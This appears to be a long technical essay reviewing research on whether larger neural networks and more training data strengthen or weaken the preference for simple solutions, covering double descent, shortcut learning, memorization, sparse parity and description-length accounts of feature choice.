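Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the volume of simple functions in a small case. Their functions take seven bits and return 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function the network computed each time. They used the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each function's 128 outputs as K.

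The probability of a function f fell roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

A particular function that takes ten more bits to describe is therefore about 1,000 times less likely. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels this effect, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any given level of complexity, whereas a function picked uniformly at random is almost always complex.

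This balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If it fell only as 2^(−0.8K), all the functions with a complexity of 100 would together be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times more likely than those with a complexity of 50.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by increasing the initial weights of networks with the tanh nonlinearity, an S-shaped curve. They estimate that when the initial weights were eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. But the networks mostly computed complex functions, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

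They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly. When the correct function was simple, the networks with small initial weights made far fewer errors. Compared with the correct function, they typically learned simpler functions, and the networks with large initial weights typically learned more complex ones. When the correct function was very complex, both did badly.

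In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues separated what a learner can represent from what it prefers. They discarded every function above a complexity limit and then raised the limit. As the limit rose, the error of a learner with no preference among the remaining functions grew steadily. The network with small initial weights rarely chose the newly allowed functions, so its error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the correct one.

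The results on network size give the volume argument less support. In tanh networks trained on small sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, test error rose with the size of the initial weights and with the number of layers, so depth can weaken the bias toward simplicity. In the seven-input networks with ReLU, the size of the initial weights barely affected the bias. In a version of the seven-input experiment that used squared error, the small network behaved much like an infinitely wide one. Mingard and colleagues conclude that network size is not an important factor in why networks generalize at all, though width may affect how well they generalize.

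### Do extra parameters strengthen the preference?

Wilson argues that larger networks do prefer simpler solutions. In his view, adding parameters lets a network fit more kinds of data and also strengthens its bias toward solutions that compress well. He says that, after training, a model with more parameters can take less memory to store than one with fewer.

Wilson's explanation relies on flat solutions, whose weights can change in many directions without raising the loss much. A flat solution is easier to compress because most of its weights can be stored at low precision. It also takes up more of parameter space. A solution that needs each of 10 weights to fall within a particular tenth of its range occupies 10⁻¹⁰ of the space, while a less flat one that needs this of 20 weights occupies 10⁻²⁰. Wilson suggests that the volume of flat solutions can grow exponentially as parameters are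 added.

Spare weights alone would not produce this growth in the example, because the ratio between the two volumes stays the same if neither solution depends on them. For the ratio to grow, the extra parameters have to create new ways of building the simple solution or reduce the number of weights it has to fix. Wilson describes the reason for the stronger compression bias as an open question.

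The bias matters because compressible solutions come with a guarantee. For N independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N),

where K is the complexity of the trained network's function, given its architecture. The number of parameters doesn't appear. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a function of 10,000 bits has a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. For a function of 1,000 bits, the limit is 8 points.

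Part of Wilson's evidence comes from effective dimensionality, a count of the directions in which the loss is steep:

N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

Here the λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and α sets the scale above which a curvature counts as large. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, N_eff is 1.9, so the data effectively determine about two parameters. Wilson cites work by Maddox and co-authors in which larger trained networks had a lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones.

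#### Larger language models and simple sequences

He also cites *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), in which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested language models on number sequences. They generated the sequences with formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it.

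The probability that GPT-3 models gave to the first 30 digits of a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller models such as Ada did.

In a second experiment comparing untrained and trained models, Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 models of three sizes generate 100,000 binary sequences of length 100. They scored each sequence by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated, so a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 scores 2. Sequences drawn uniformly at random scored 98.36 on average.

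| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained models had a slight bias toward repetition, which was the same at every size. Larger models produced simpler sequences than smaller ones only after training. If extra parameters increased the share of simple functions among random weight settings, we might expect some sign of it before training, although this measure could be too crude to detect it.

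The trained models learned from text, which is full of repetition and structure, so the larger ones may simply have learned that structure better. A simple output also doesn't imply a simple network. A language model that prints zeros after one prompt can write an essay after another, so it needs a longer description than a program that prints only zeros.

Another result from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that a bigger model doesn't always have a strong enough preference for simplicity. ViT-B/16, a large vision transformer, reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the much smaller GoogLeNet reached 93.8%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the transformer reached 81.1% and GoogLeNet 69.8%. A combination of the two models, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, matched the better model on each dataset. The two architectures differ in much more than size, but here the preference for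 the simpler model had to come from an explicit penalty.

### Does training find the largest region?

If volume decides which solution a network learns, picking weights at random until they fit the training data should work about as well as gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews two tests that seemed to disagree. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 training examples, found that random picking did worse. E. Yang and co-authors, using larger datasets, found that typical solutions with low training loss often did as well as those from well-tuned SGD, though in one case this advantage vanished in wide networks.

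Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used small convolutional networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite but too large to count one by one. They therefore used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives results on MNIST for two widths of the fully connected layer. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example.

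| Training examples | Random, 64 units | Gradient descent, 64 units | Random, 128 units | Gradient descent, 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 77.1% | 89.0% |

For the narrower network, the advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30 points to 13.5 as the amount of data grew. Volume therefore explains more of the result when there is more data, but the remaining gap is still large, so gradient descent found solutions that are unusual among all those that fit.

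Doubling the width improved the typical solution's accuracy by about two points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the change ranged from −0.1 to 1.7 points. An extra convolutional layer helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three. These results weakly support the idea that width increases the share of good solutions. The experiments did not test simplicity, because Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy, not complexity. They also caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

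### Double descent

Another argument that larger networks find simpler solutions starts from double descent. As a network grows while its training set stays fixed, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit all its training examples. OpenAI reports double descent in convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. Wrong labels in the training data make the peak larger, and without them the peak is easy to miss.

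Polynomials show why the error might fall again. Exactly one polynomial of degree 9 or lower passes through ten given points, and it may swing wildly between them. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 20 or lower pass through the same points, and some of them are much smoother. This larger class still contains the wild solution, so a learner benefits only if it prefers the smooth ones. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) quotes the same explanation from Belkin and co-authors, who first described the pattern in modern machine learning and argued that a richer class of functions makes it possible to fit the data with a simpler function.

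The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) went further in *Inductive biases stick around*, arguing that past the threshold, larger networks find simpler solutions if SGD's inductive bias is roughly a preference for simplicity. Small and large networks there both have zero training error, but the large ones do better on test data. The training loss can't explain the difference, so he attributes it to inductive bias. He was interested in simple solutions because mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, may be among them.

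Hubinger makes the strict version of the claim only for networks with zero training error on the same data. He also doubts that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity when noise is included, because their weights contain so much of it at random. He expects their complexity to be lower only if one could exclude that noise and measure the "essential complexity".

#### Could something other than simplicity cause the second fall?

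Better test performance doesn't by itself show that a solution is simpler. In a comment on Hubinger's post, FactorialCode asked whether double descent would also occur if one averaged over all plausible networks instead of taking the single one that SGD finds. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tested an approximate version of this, using five-layer convolutional networks of many widths trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced at random. Single networks showed the usual peak in test loss, but an average over networks sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent showed no pronounced peak.

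They also replaced all the labels with random ones. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 1/10 for every class, which gives a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they assigned high probabilities to wrong classes, while the sampled average had a loss of 2.303. Single networks still showed a clear peak, even though these data contain no simple rule that a larger network could learn.

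Much of the peak may therefore come from relying on one arbitrary solution. Larger networks could recover because each solution makes less extreme predictions, whether or not it has a shorter description. Cheng and Spiegel don't claim to have settled this for the 20% case, where other sources of error could also contribute.

People also disagree about what "simple" means here. Replying to Hubinger, John Maxwell pointed out that people use the word both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. The polynomial example and the spectral bias of very wide networks both support a preference for smoothness, but neither shows that SGD tends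 to find functions with short descriptions.

#### Does it happen in ordinary training?

Engineers often use early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. The commenter samsamoa objected to Hubinger's argument, saying that with early stopping, double descent disappears and larger models do steadily better. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak but maintained that larger models still have better inductive biases. Samsamoa thought that greater capacity and better bias both improve performance gradually at every size, with no sudden change at the threshold. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes a milder effect, with early stopping making double descent less pronounced.

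Regularization creates a similar problem for the idea that simplicity only breaks ties between perfect fits. Weight decay acts at every training step and model size, so if it is the source of the preference for simplicity, it is unclear why that preference seems to matter only past the threshold. Weight decay can't be the only source, because double descent also appears without regularization. The assumptions built into a model matter too. Chicago Booth describes a Bayesian analysis by Polson and Sokolov in which the choice of prior (the range of parameter values considered plausible in advance) determines whether double descent appears.

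Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hubinger that if double descent implies that larger models are simpler, this suggests something odd is happening with double descent. He accepted that the effect is real in some situations but was not convinced that it occurs in most realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their training data, so the region past the threshold would be irrelevant to them.

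This last objection matters because most of the evidence for the move toward abstract features comes from language models. Wilson notes that large language models often have too few parameters to count as overparametrized. Hubinger's strict comparison of networks with zero training error then doesn't apply to those models. Only his looser claim, that larger models are generally better at finding simple solutions, could help explain the trend.

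### Is a simpler solution a more abstract one?

For red squares and blue circles, a preference for simplicity may favour colour, the less abstract rule, over shape. Scimeca and colleagues' networks needed far fewer parameters to fit colour labels than shape labels, which suggests that colour is the simpler rule for a convolutional network. Suppose only these two rules fit the data, the colour rule is three bits shorter, and a rule's volume falls as 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits. The colour rule then has 8/9, or 89%, of the volume. If a larger network had a stronger bias, with volume falling as 2^(−2K), colour's share would rise to 98%.

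The guarantee for compressible solutions wouldn't reveal the problem, because it covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and the colour rule makes no mistakes on red squares and blue circles. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for the opposite preference on hard problems. If a simple solution seems to work on a problem that has gone unsolved for decades, it probably relies on superficial features and misses what stays constant about a concept.

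A preference for simplicity can favour abstraction when the data are more varied. Suppose the training images show squares and circles in 20 colours, and the label always matches the shape. A network could learn a separate shape rule for each colour or one rule for all of them. If each rule takes 100 bits, the separate rules take 2,000 bits and the shared rule takes 100. The same may apply to languages, since storing a fact once takes less information than storing it separately in English, French and Chinese.

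If larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, widening a network should therefore make it rely more on colour when it is trained only on red squares and blue circles, but make it more likely to share one shape feature across colours when it is trained on all 20. If widening instead weakens the penalty on complexity, as some evidence suggests, both effects should reverse.

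## Why might larger networks accept more complex solutions?

Widening a network may weaken its preference for simple solutions. The clearest evidence comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The networks could learn either a simple, general solution or a more complex one that memorized the set, and wider networks were quicker to memorize.

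### Two ways to solve the same tasks

In the simplest setting, an urn holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network receives a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The training sequences come from D different urns, and D is called the task diversity. The network has to infer the urn's proportions from the sequence. This is a form of in-context learning, which means adapting to examples in the input without changing any weights.

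The memorizing predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the D training urns, while the generalizing predictor assumes that the urn could have any proportions. Each makes the best possible predictions if its assumption is correct.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the sequence so far has three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on the first urn and gives red a probability of 0.89. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each color and gives red 4/6, or 0.67. The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns, but the generalizing predictor would be closer to the true probability for a new urn with 60% red balls.

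The other two settings have the same structure. In linear regression, each sequence contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule with some noise. The memorizing predictor weighs the D rules from training, while the generalizing one fits a new rule to the pairs. In classification, the last item is a noisy copy of an earlier one, and the network must label it. The memorizing predictor recalls the label from training and ignores the rest of the sequence, while the generalizing one copies the label from similar items in the sequence.

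In all three settings, the transformers soon behaved like one of these predictors or a mixture of the two. With few tasks, they memorized almost from the start, and with many, they were still generalizing after 100,000 steps. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized first and memorized later, which researchers call transient generalization.

### A loss advantage against a complexity penalty

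Wurgaft and colleagues explain these changes with one formula:

log-odds of memorizing = g · N^(1−a) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b).

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors in bits, and a, b and g are fitted constants. The logarithms are natural. At log-odds of 0, the network's predictions are an equal mixture of the two predictors, and at log-odds of 2, the memorizing predictor has 88% of the weight.

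The first term is the evidence from training, which would grow in proportion to N for an ideal Bayesian learner. In a real network the loss falls with diminishing returns, so the evidence grows only as N^(1−a). The second term, the simplicity bias, gives each predictor an initial probability proportional to 2^(−K^b). This is similar to the 2^(−K) in the volume argument, except that b can make the penalty milder.

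To estimate K, the researchers used four compression programs to compress each predictor's code, along with any data it needs, and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor needs a table of every training task, so K_M grows with D while K_G hardly changes.

They fitted the three constants separately for each of 72 experimental conditions. Each condition had 11 training runs, with D ranging from 4 to 4,096. They used 80% of the combinations of D and training time for fitting and the rest for testing. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions in linear regression. In classification it matched 92% of the predictions, and in the urn setting the rank correlation was 0.97.

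Transient generalization follows from the formula because the penalty is fixed while the evidence keeps growing. The formula also predicts that the time to memorization rises faster than D. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction with runs of up to 10 million steps, and it held well except in the two longest runs, where memorization came later than predicted.

With enough tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so ΔL is close to zero and the network might never memorize. Raventós and co-authors earlier claimed that above a threshold of task diversity, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. In the new experiments, networks above that threshold got closer to both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster.

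### The penalty shrinks with width

Wurgaft and colleagues' central result for inductive bias is that the exponent b fell exponentially with the width of the feedforward layers, which process each position in a sequence separately. For a hypothetical example of how sensitive the outcome is to b, suppose K_M is 1,000 bits, K_G is 100 bits, a = 0.5 and g · ΔL = 0.1.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
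| Complexity penalty | 15.0 | 2.7 |
| Initial odds against memorizing | 3.2 million to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Steps until the two are equally likely | 22,500 | 750 |

The network with the smaller exponent starts to favour memorization 30 times sooner. Adding tasks delays this crossover. If quadrupling the number of tasks raises K_M to 4,000 bits, the crossover at b = 0.5 moves from 22,500 steps to about 136,000, even if ΔL stays the same.

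Some of what b measures may be capacity rather than preference. With 4,096 urns and eight types of ball, the memorizing predictor's table has 32,768 entries. The urn transformers had a single layer, with only about 4,000 feedforward weights at 32 feedforward units and about 66,000 at 512. The narrow network may have been unable to store the table.

The learning rate was also the same at every width, whereas μP would have reduced it for some of the weights in wider networks. The wide networks may therefore have been further along in training. Faster learning should mostly increase the fitted g, but a larger g and a smaller b both make memorization happen earlier, so the fit may not separate them perfectly.

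Program length is also an imperfect measure of what is simple for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the code for the two predictors compressed to similar sizes, yet the networks clearly favoured memorization when there were few tasks. The researchers had to multiply the generalizing predictor's code size by five to get a good fit.

A theory of the training process might avoid such adjustments. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact course of training for a single layer of linear attention on a similar regression task. But the input size fixes the number of weights in the model, so it has no separate width to vary.

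### Shortcuts plus memorized exceptions

A larger network can also rely more on a shortcut, because it can memorize the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this in two image tasks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network had to recognize blond hair, which was much more common among the women. In Waterbirds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matched the type of bird. During training, the researchers gave extra weight to the exceptions, such as blond men and waterbirds on land.

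"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" measured worst-group error, the error on the combination of label and shortcut where the network did worst. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the paper trained a classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% once there were enough combinations to fit every training image.

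One explanation is that a network able to fit every training example tends to learn the solution that requires memorizing the fewest. Suppose 1,000 training images of squares and circles are labelled by shape. Colour matches the label in 950 of them, and the other 50 are exceptions. The shape is too blurry to read correctly in 15% of the matching images and 15% of the exceptions. To balance the two groups, training counts each exception 19 times.

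A network too small to memorize any images incurs a loss for every image its rule gets wrong. The colour rule gets the 50 exceptions wrong, for a total loss of 950, while the shape rule gets 150 images wrong, for a total loss of 285, so the small network does better with shape. A large network can reach zero error with either rule by memorizing the images that the rule gets wrong, so the extra weights on errors no longer matter. It has to memorize 50 images if it uses colour and 150 if it uses shape.

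Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with many extra noise inputs that let it memorize individual examples. Each memorized example adds to the sum of squared weights, and training selects the solution with the smallest sum. If the shortcut has few enough exceptions and is much less noisy than the intended feature, the classifier's worst-group error is at least 2/3, but it can be below 1/4 without the noise inputs. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance of at most one exception in 2,001 examples, but simulations showed the same pattern with one in ten.

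The explanation suggests discarding most of the data as a remedy. If only 50 ordinary images remain alongside the 50 exceptions, a network that uses colour must still memorize 50 images, but one that uses shape must memorize only 15. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data. With balanced data, increasing the width reduced worst-group error.

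#### How general is the effect?

Later work suggests that the harm depends on how the model is trained. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that worst-group error was high at every size when training gave the exceptions no extra weight. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined that case more broadly, varying the width and depth of several image and language models. Larger models did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

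LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the way researchers balance the classes can reverse the trend. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12% among those that fitted all their training data and up to 40% among those that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it. According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), the trend need not be steady either, because error on a minority group can peak at different model sizes, depending on the ratio of features to training examples.

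### More units, more chances to find a hard feature

Width can also help a network find a general rule that a narrow network would miss. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) argues that each hidden unit is like a lottery ticket, because its random initial weights may happen to suit the task. A wider network has more units, so it is more likely to have one with suitable weights.

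In the sparse parity problem, k of d switches control a light, and flipping any one of the k changes its state. The learner sees random settings of all d switches and whether the light is on for each setting. Knowing only some of the k switches gives no information about the light, so the learner has no easier partial rule to start from. In the lazy regime, a network needs about d^k examples at any width.

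In their theory, each unit starts out connected to a small random set of switches. Suppose 4 of 50 switches matter and each unit starts with 10. About one unit in 1,100 then starts with all four. Ignoring constants and some other factors, such a unit can identify the right switches from 10³, or 1,000, examples, while a unit connected to all 50 would need 50³, or 125,000. The chance of having at least one lucky unit rises quickly with width:

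| Width | Chance of at least one lucky unit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% |

Edelman and colleagues tested the idea in about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and between 100 and a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. This was also true with ordinary initial weights, for which they have no proof, but networks did better when each unit started out connected to two switches. In some narrower networks, more data made success less likely, but this did not happen at larger widths.

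They also trained networks on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data, where often only a few columns matter. Width helped almost every time, even on small samples of the data, and some networks outperformed tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. They call these results preliminary.

Tsoy and Konstantinov found that extra units mostly become duplicates once the network has covered a few directions. The parity problem with 50 switches has 230,300 possible sets of four, so a network can keep gaining from extra units for much longer, and the two results may not conflict.

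### Memorization or a more general feature?

If a wider network has a weaker preference for simplicity, it could either memorize exceptions or learn a harder rule that covers them. Which it does should depend largely on which takes fewer bits to describe. In the example of the 1,000 images, suppose that the colour rule takes 10 bits to state, the shape rule takes 100, and each memorized image takes 10. The totals below are for solutions that fit every image.

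| Exceptions to colour | Blurry shapes | Colour plus exceptions | Shape plus exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 510 bits | 100 bits |
| 5 | 0 | 60 bits | 100 bits |
| 50 | 150 | 510 bits | 1,600 bits |

With a strong enough penalty on complexity, a learner would use colour alone in every row and tolerate the errors. As the penalty weakens, it would switch to shape in the first row, but in the other two it would keep the colour rule and memorize the exceptions. Weakening the penalty therefore leads to the more general feature only if the shortcut has many exceptions and the intended feature is reliable. This calculation assumes a fixed dataset, and the result can change as the dataset grows.

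In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the general solution was also the simpler one, so a weaker penalty on complexity could only favour memorizing the table of tasks, as the transformers did. Higher task diversity worked against memorization by making that table longer. For the parity problem, the general rule is hard to find but short. Naming 4 of 50 switches takes about 18 bits, while memorizing whether the light is on in 1,000 examples takes 1,000 bits. Edelman and colleagues' results therefore don't require a weaker simplicity bias. Their wide networks could have had the same preference for simplicity as narrow ones but been more likely to find the short rule.

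Training must also be able to reach the simpler solution. With too few examples, a parity network trained in the lazy regime can only memorize, however wide it is. The length of training also matters. Some of Edelman and colleagues' networks fitted their training data long before they found the rule, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers generalized first. Stopping early would therefore have favored memorization in the first experiment and generalization in the second.

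### Can size also strengthen simplicity bias?

Other researchers have argued that larger networks find simpler solutions, but they measured different things:

| Evidence | What it measures | In larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Maddox and co-authors | Number of directions in which the loss is steep | Lower |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Length of the repeating pattern in generated sequences | Shorter after training |
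| Wurgaft and colleagues | Fitted penalty on compressed program size | Weaker |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Worst-group error with upweighted exceptions | Higher |
| Edelman and colleagues | Success at finding a hidden rule | Higher |

The same network can be more complex by one of these measures and simpler by another. For example, a colour rule with a list of exceptions needs a long program but may require a smaller sum of squared weights than the alternatives.

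The comparisons also differ in whether the solutions fit the data equally well. Sagawa and colleagues' large networks had zero training error, as the strict form of the double-descent argument requires, and they seemed to learn the perfect fit with the least memorization. The small networks looked less reliant on the shortcut because they couldn't memorize its exceptions. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the memorizing predictor nearly always had the lower loss. A wide network could prefer the simplest of several equally good fits and still accept more complexity than a narrow one would for a lower loss.

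The formula with b doesn't allow for this, since a smaller b also weakens the preference between equally good fits. But the experiments hardly tested that part of the formula, because the two predictors rarely had nearly the same loss.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed a model in which widening weakens one source of simplicity bias but leaves another in place. It is a two-layer network that trains only its output weights, with a penalty of strength λ on their squares. If the width n is much larger than the number of training examples N, its predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty of strength

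(m/N) · R + (m/(c·n)) · λ.

Here m is the number of input values, R measures how nonlinear the hidden units are, and c is another constant that depends on the nonlinearity. The second term disappears as the network widens, but the first doesn't depend on width.

A penalty on squared coefficients encourages shortcuts because it gives some of the weight to a spurious input, as in the diagonal linear network with large initial weights. With 2,000 examples, 800 input values and no explicit penalty, tanh units produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious feature. With nearly linear units, the effective penalty was about 0.005, and the model hardly relied on that feature. Ordinary linear regression without a penalty does not rely on it on average, as long as there are enough examples to determine the coefficients.

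Large language models often can't fit all their training data, so the more relevant question for them is how much complexity a network will accept for a lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence on this, but their transformers had at most a few hundred feedforward units per layer, and nobody has shown that b keeps falling at the widths of current models.

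## How does more data change which feature is used?

As its training set grows, a network can move from an easy shortcut to a more reliable rule, and then to a complicated rule that works only in the settings the training data cover. More complicated rules are harder to learn but make fewer errors on the training data, and the number of errors they avoid grows with the training set. More data can therefore lead a network to adopt more abstract features, or to abandon them for complicated rules that work in fewer settings.

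### The data window for a robust rule

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues score each rule by its description length. For N training examples, and leaving out the noise in the labels that no rule could predict, this is

total cost = fixed cost + N × excess loss.

Stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, and the rule's excess loss is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct its errors. An idealized learner uses the rule with the lowest total number of bits over all the examples.

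Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs from several places. A shortcut rule uses water in the background, while a robust rule uses the bird's body. An environment-specific rule also identifies where the photograph was taken and factors in which birds are common there. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Fixed cost (bits) | Excess loss (bits per example) | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
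|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 0.20 | 250 | 2,050 | 20,050 |
| Robust | 500 | 0.05 | 550 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Environment-specific | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The shortcut requires the fewest total bits below N = 3,000. The robust rule takes 450 more bits to state but saves 0.15 bits per example, so the two totals are equal at 3,000 examples. The robust rule then requires the fewest bits until N = 90,000, where the environment-specific rule's savings on the examples equal the extra 4,500 bits it takes to state. Above 90,000, the learner uses the environment-specific rule and may do badly on photographs from a new place.

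The range of dataset sizes that favors the robust rule can move or disappear. More varied training photographs would make the shortcut fail more often, and if the shortcut's excess loss rose to 0.40, the range would start at about 1,300 examples. If the environment-specific rule took only 600 bits to describe, it would overtake the shortcut at 2,750 examples, and the robust rule would never have the shortest total description.

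### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a network that had to sort images of handwritten digits into "below 5" and "5 or more". The images came from two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so red meant "5 or more" in one and "below 5" in the other.

In the first test, colour matched the label in the 75% of images that came from the same environment, while the digit matched it in every image. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit.

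In the second test, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. With 15% of the labels flipped, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each image had a watermark in its last column of pixels, chosen from a set of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment, and the colour then gave the label exactly. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then fell as the networks learned to use the watermarks.

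To estimate the fixed number of bits needed to describe a rule, the researchers trained networks from scratch on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature was informative. After each training run, they measured the excess loss on the next examples, and then they added up these losses. If a network loses 1 extra bit on each of the first 100 examples, 0.1 bits on each of the next 1,000 and nothing after that, the total is 200 bits. A rule is simple by this measure if the network learns it quickly.

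The researchers repeated the tests with different amounts of noise and with 1 to 100 watermark patterns per environment. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched at smaller dataset sizes when the shortcut was noisier, and at larger ones when there were more watermark patterns. However, the real networks switched gradually and probably used a mixture of features near the predicted point.

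The agreement is close, but the theory can predict which feature a network will use only when given how fast the network learns each feature alone. It doesn't explain why a network learns colour faster than digits. All the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, so the experiments don't show how the window moves as networks grow.

### The Bayesian version

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a similar formula for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, based on how well it fits the data. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compare different regions of parameter space by their free energy:

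free energy ≈ N × loss + λ log N + constant.

The region with the lowest free energy has most of the probability. The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as the limit on loss gets stricter. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small.

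For one weight w with a loss of w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. In a model with d weights that each affect the predictions separately, λ is d/2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that this case gives the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models. But if the loss is (w₁w₂)², λ is only 1/2 for the two weights together, because either one can take any value while the other is zero. Neural networks have many redundancies like this, so their λ can be far below half the number of weights.

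Urdshals and colleagues also proved that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the model and the data can be encoded together in about λ log N more than the length of the shortest possible code for the data. This extra description length grows with N because more data make it worthwhile to state the weights more precisely. For a model without redundancy, the extra length is about 5 bits per weight with 1,000 examples and 10 bits with a million.

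The "fixed" number of bits in the bird example would therefore rise with the amount of data. Suppose λ is 39 higher for the robust rule than for the shortcut, and 390 higher for the environment-specific rule than for the robust rule. With base-2 logarithms, these differences give the original 450 and 4,500 bits at N = 3,000. The window therefore still opens at 3,000 examples, but it closes at about 133,000 instead of 90,000.

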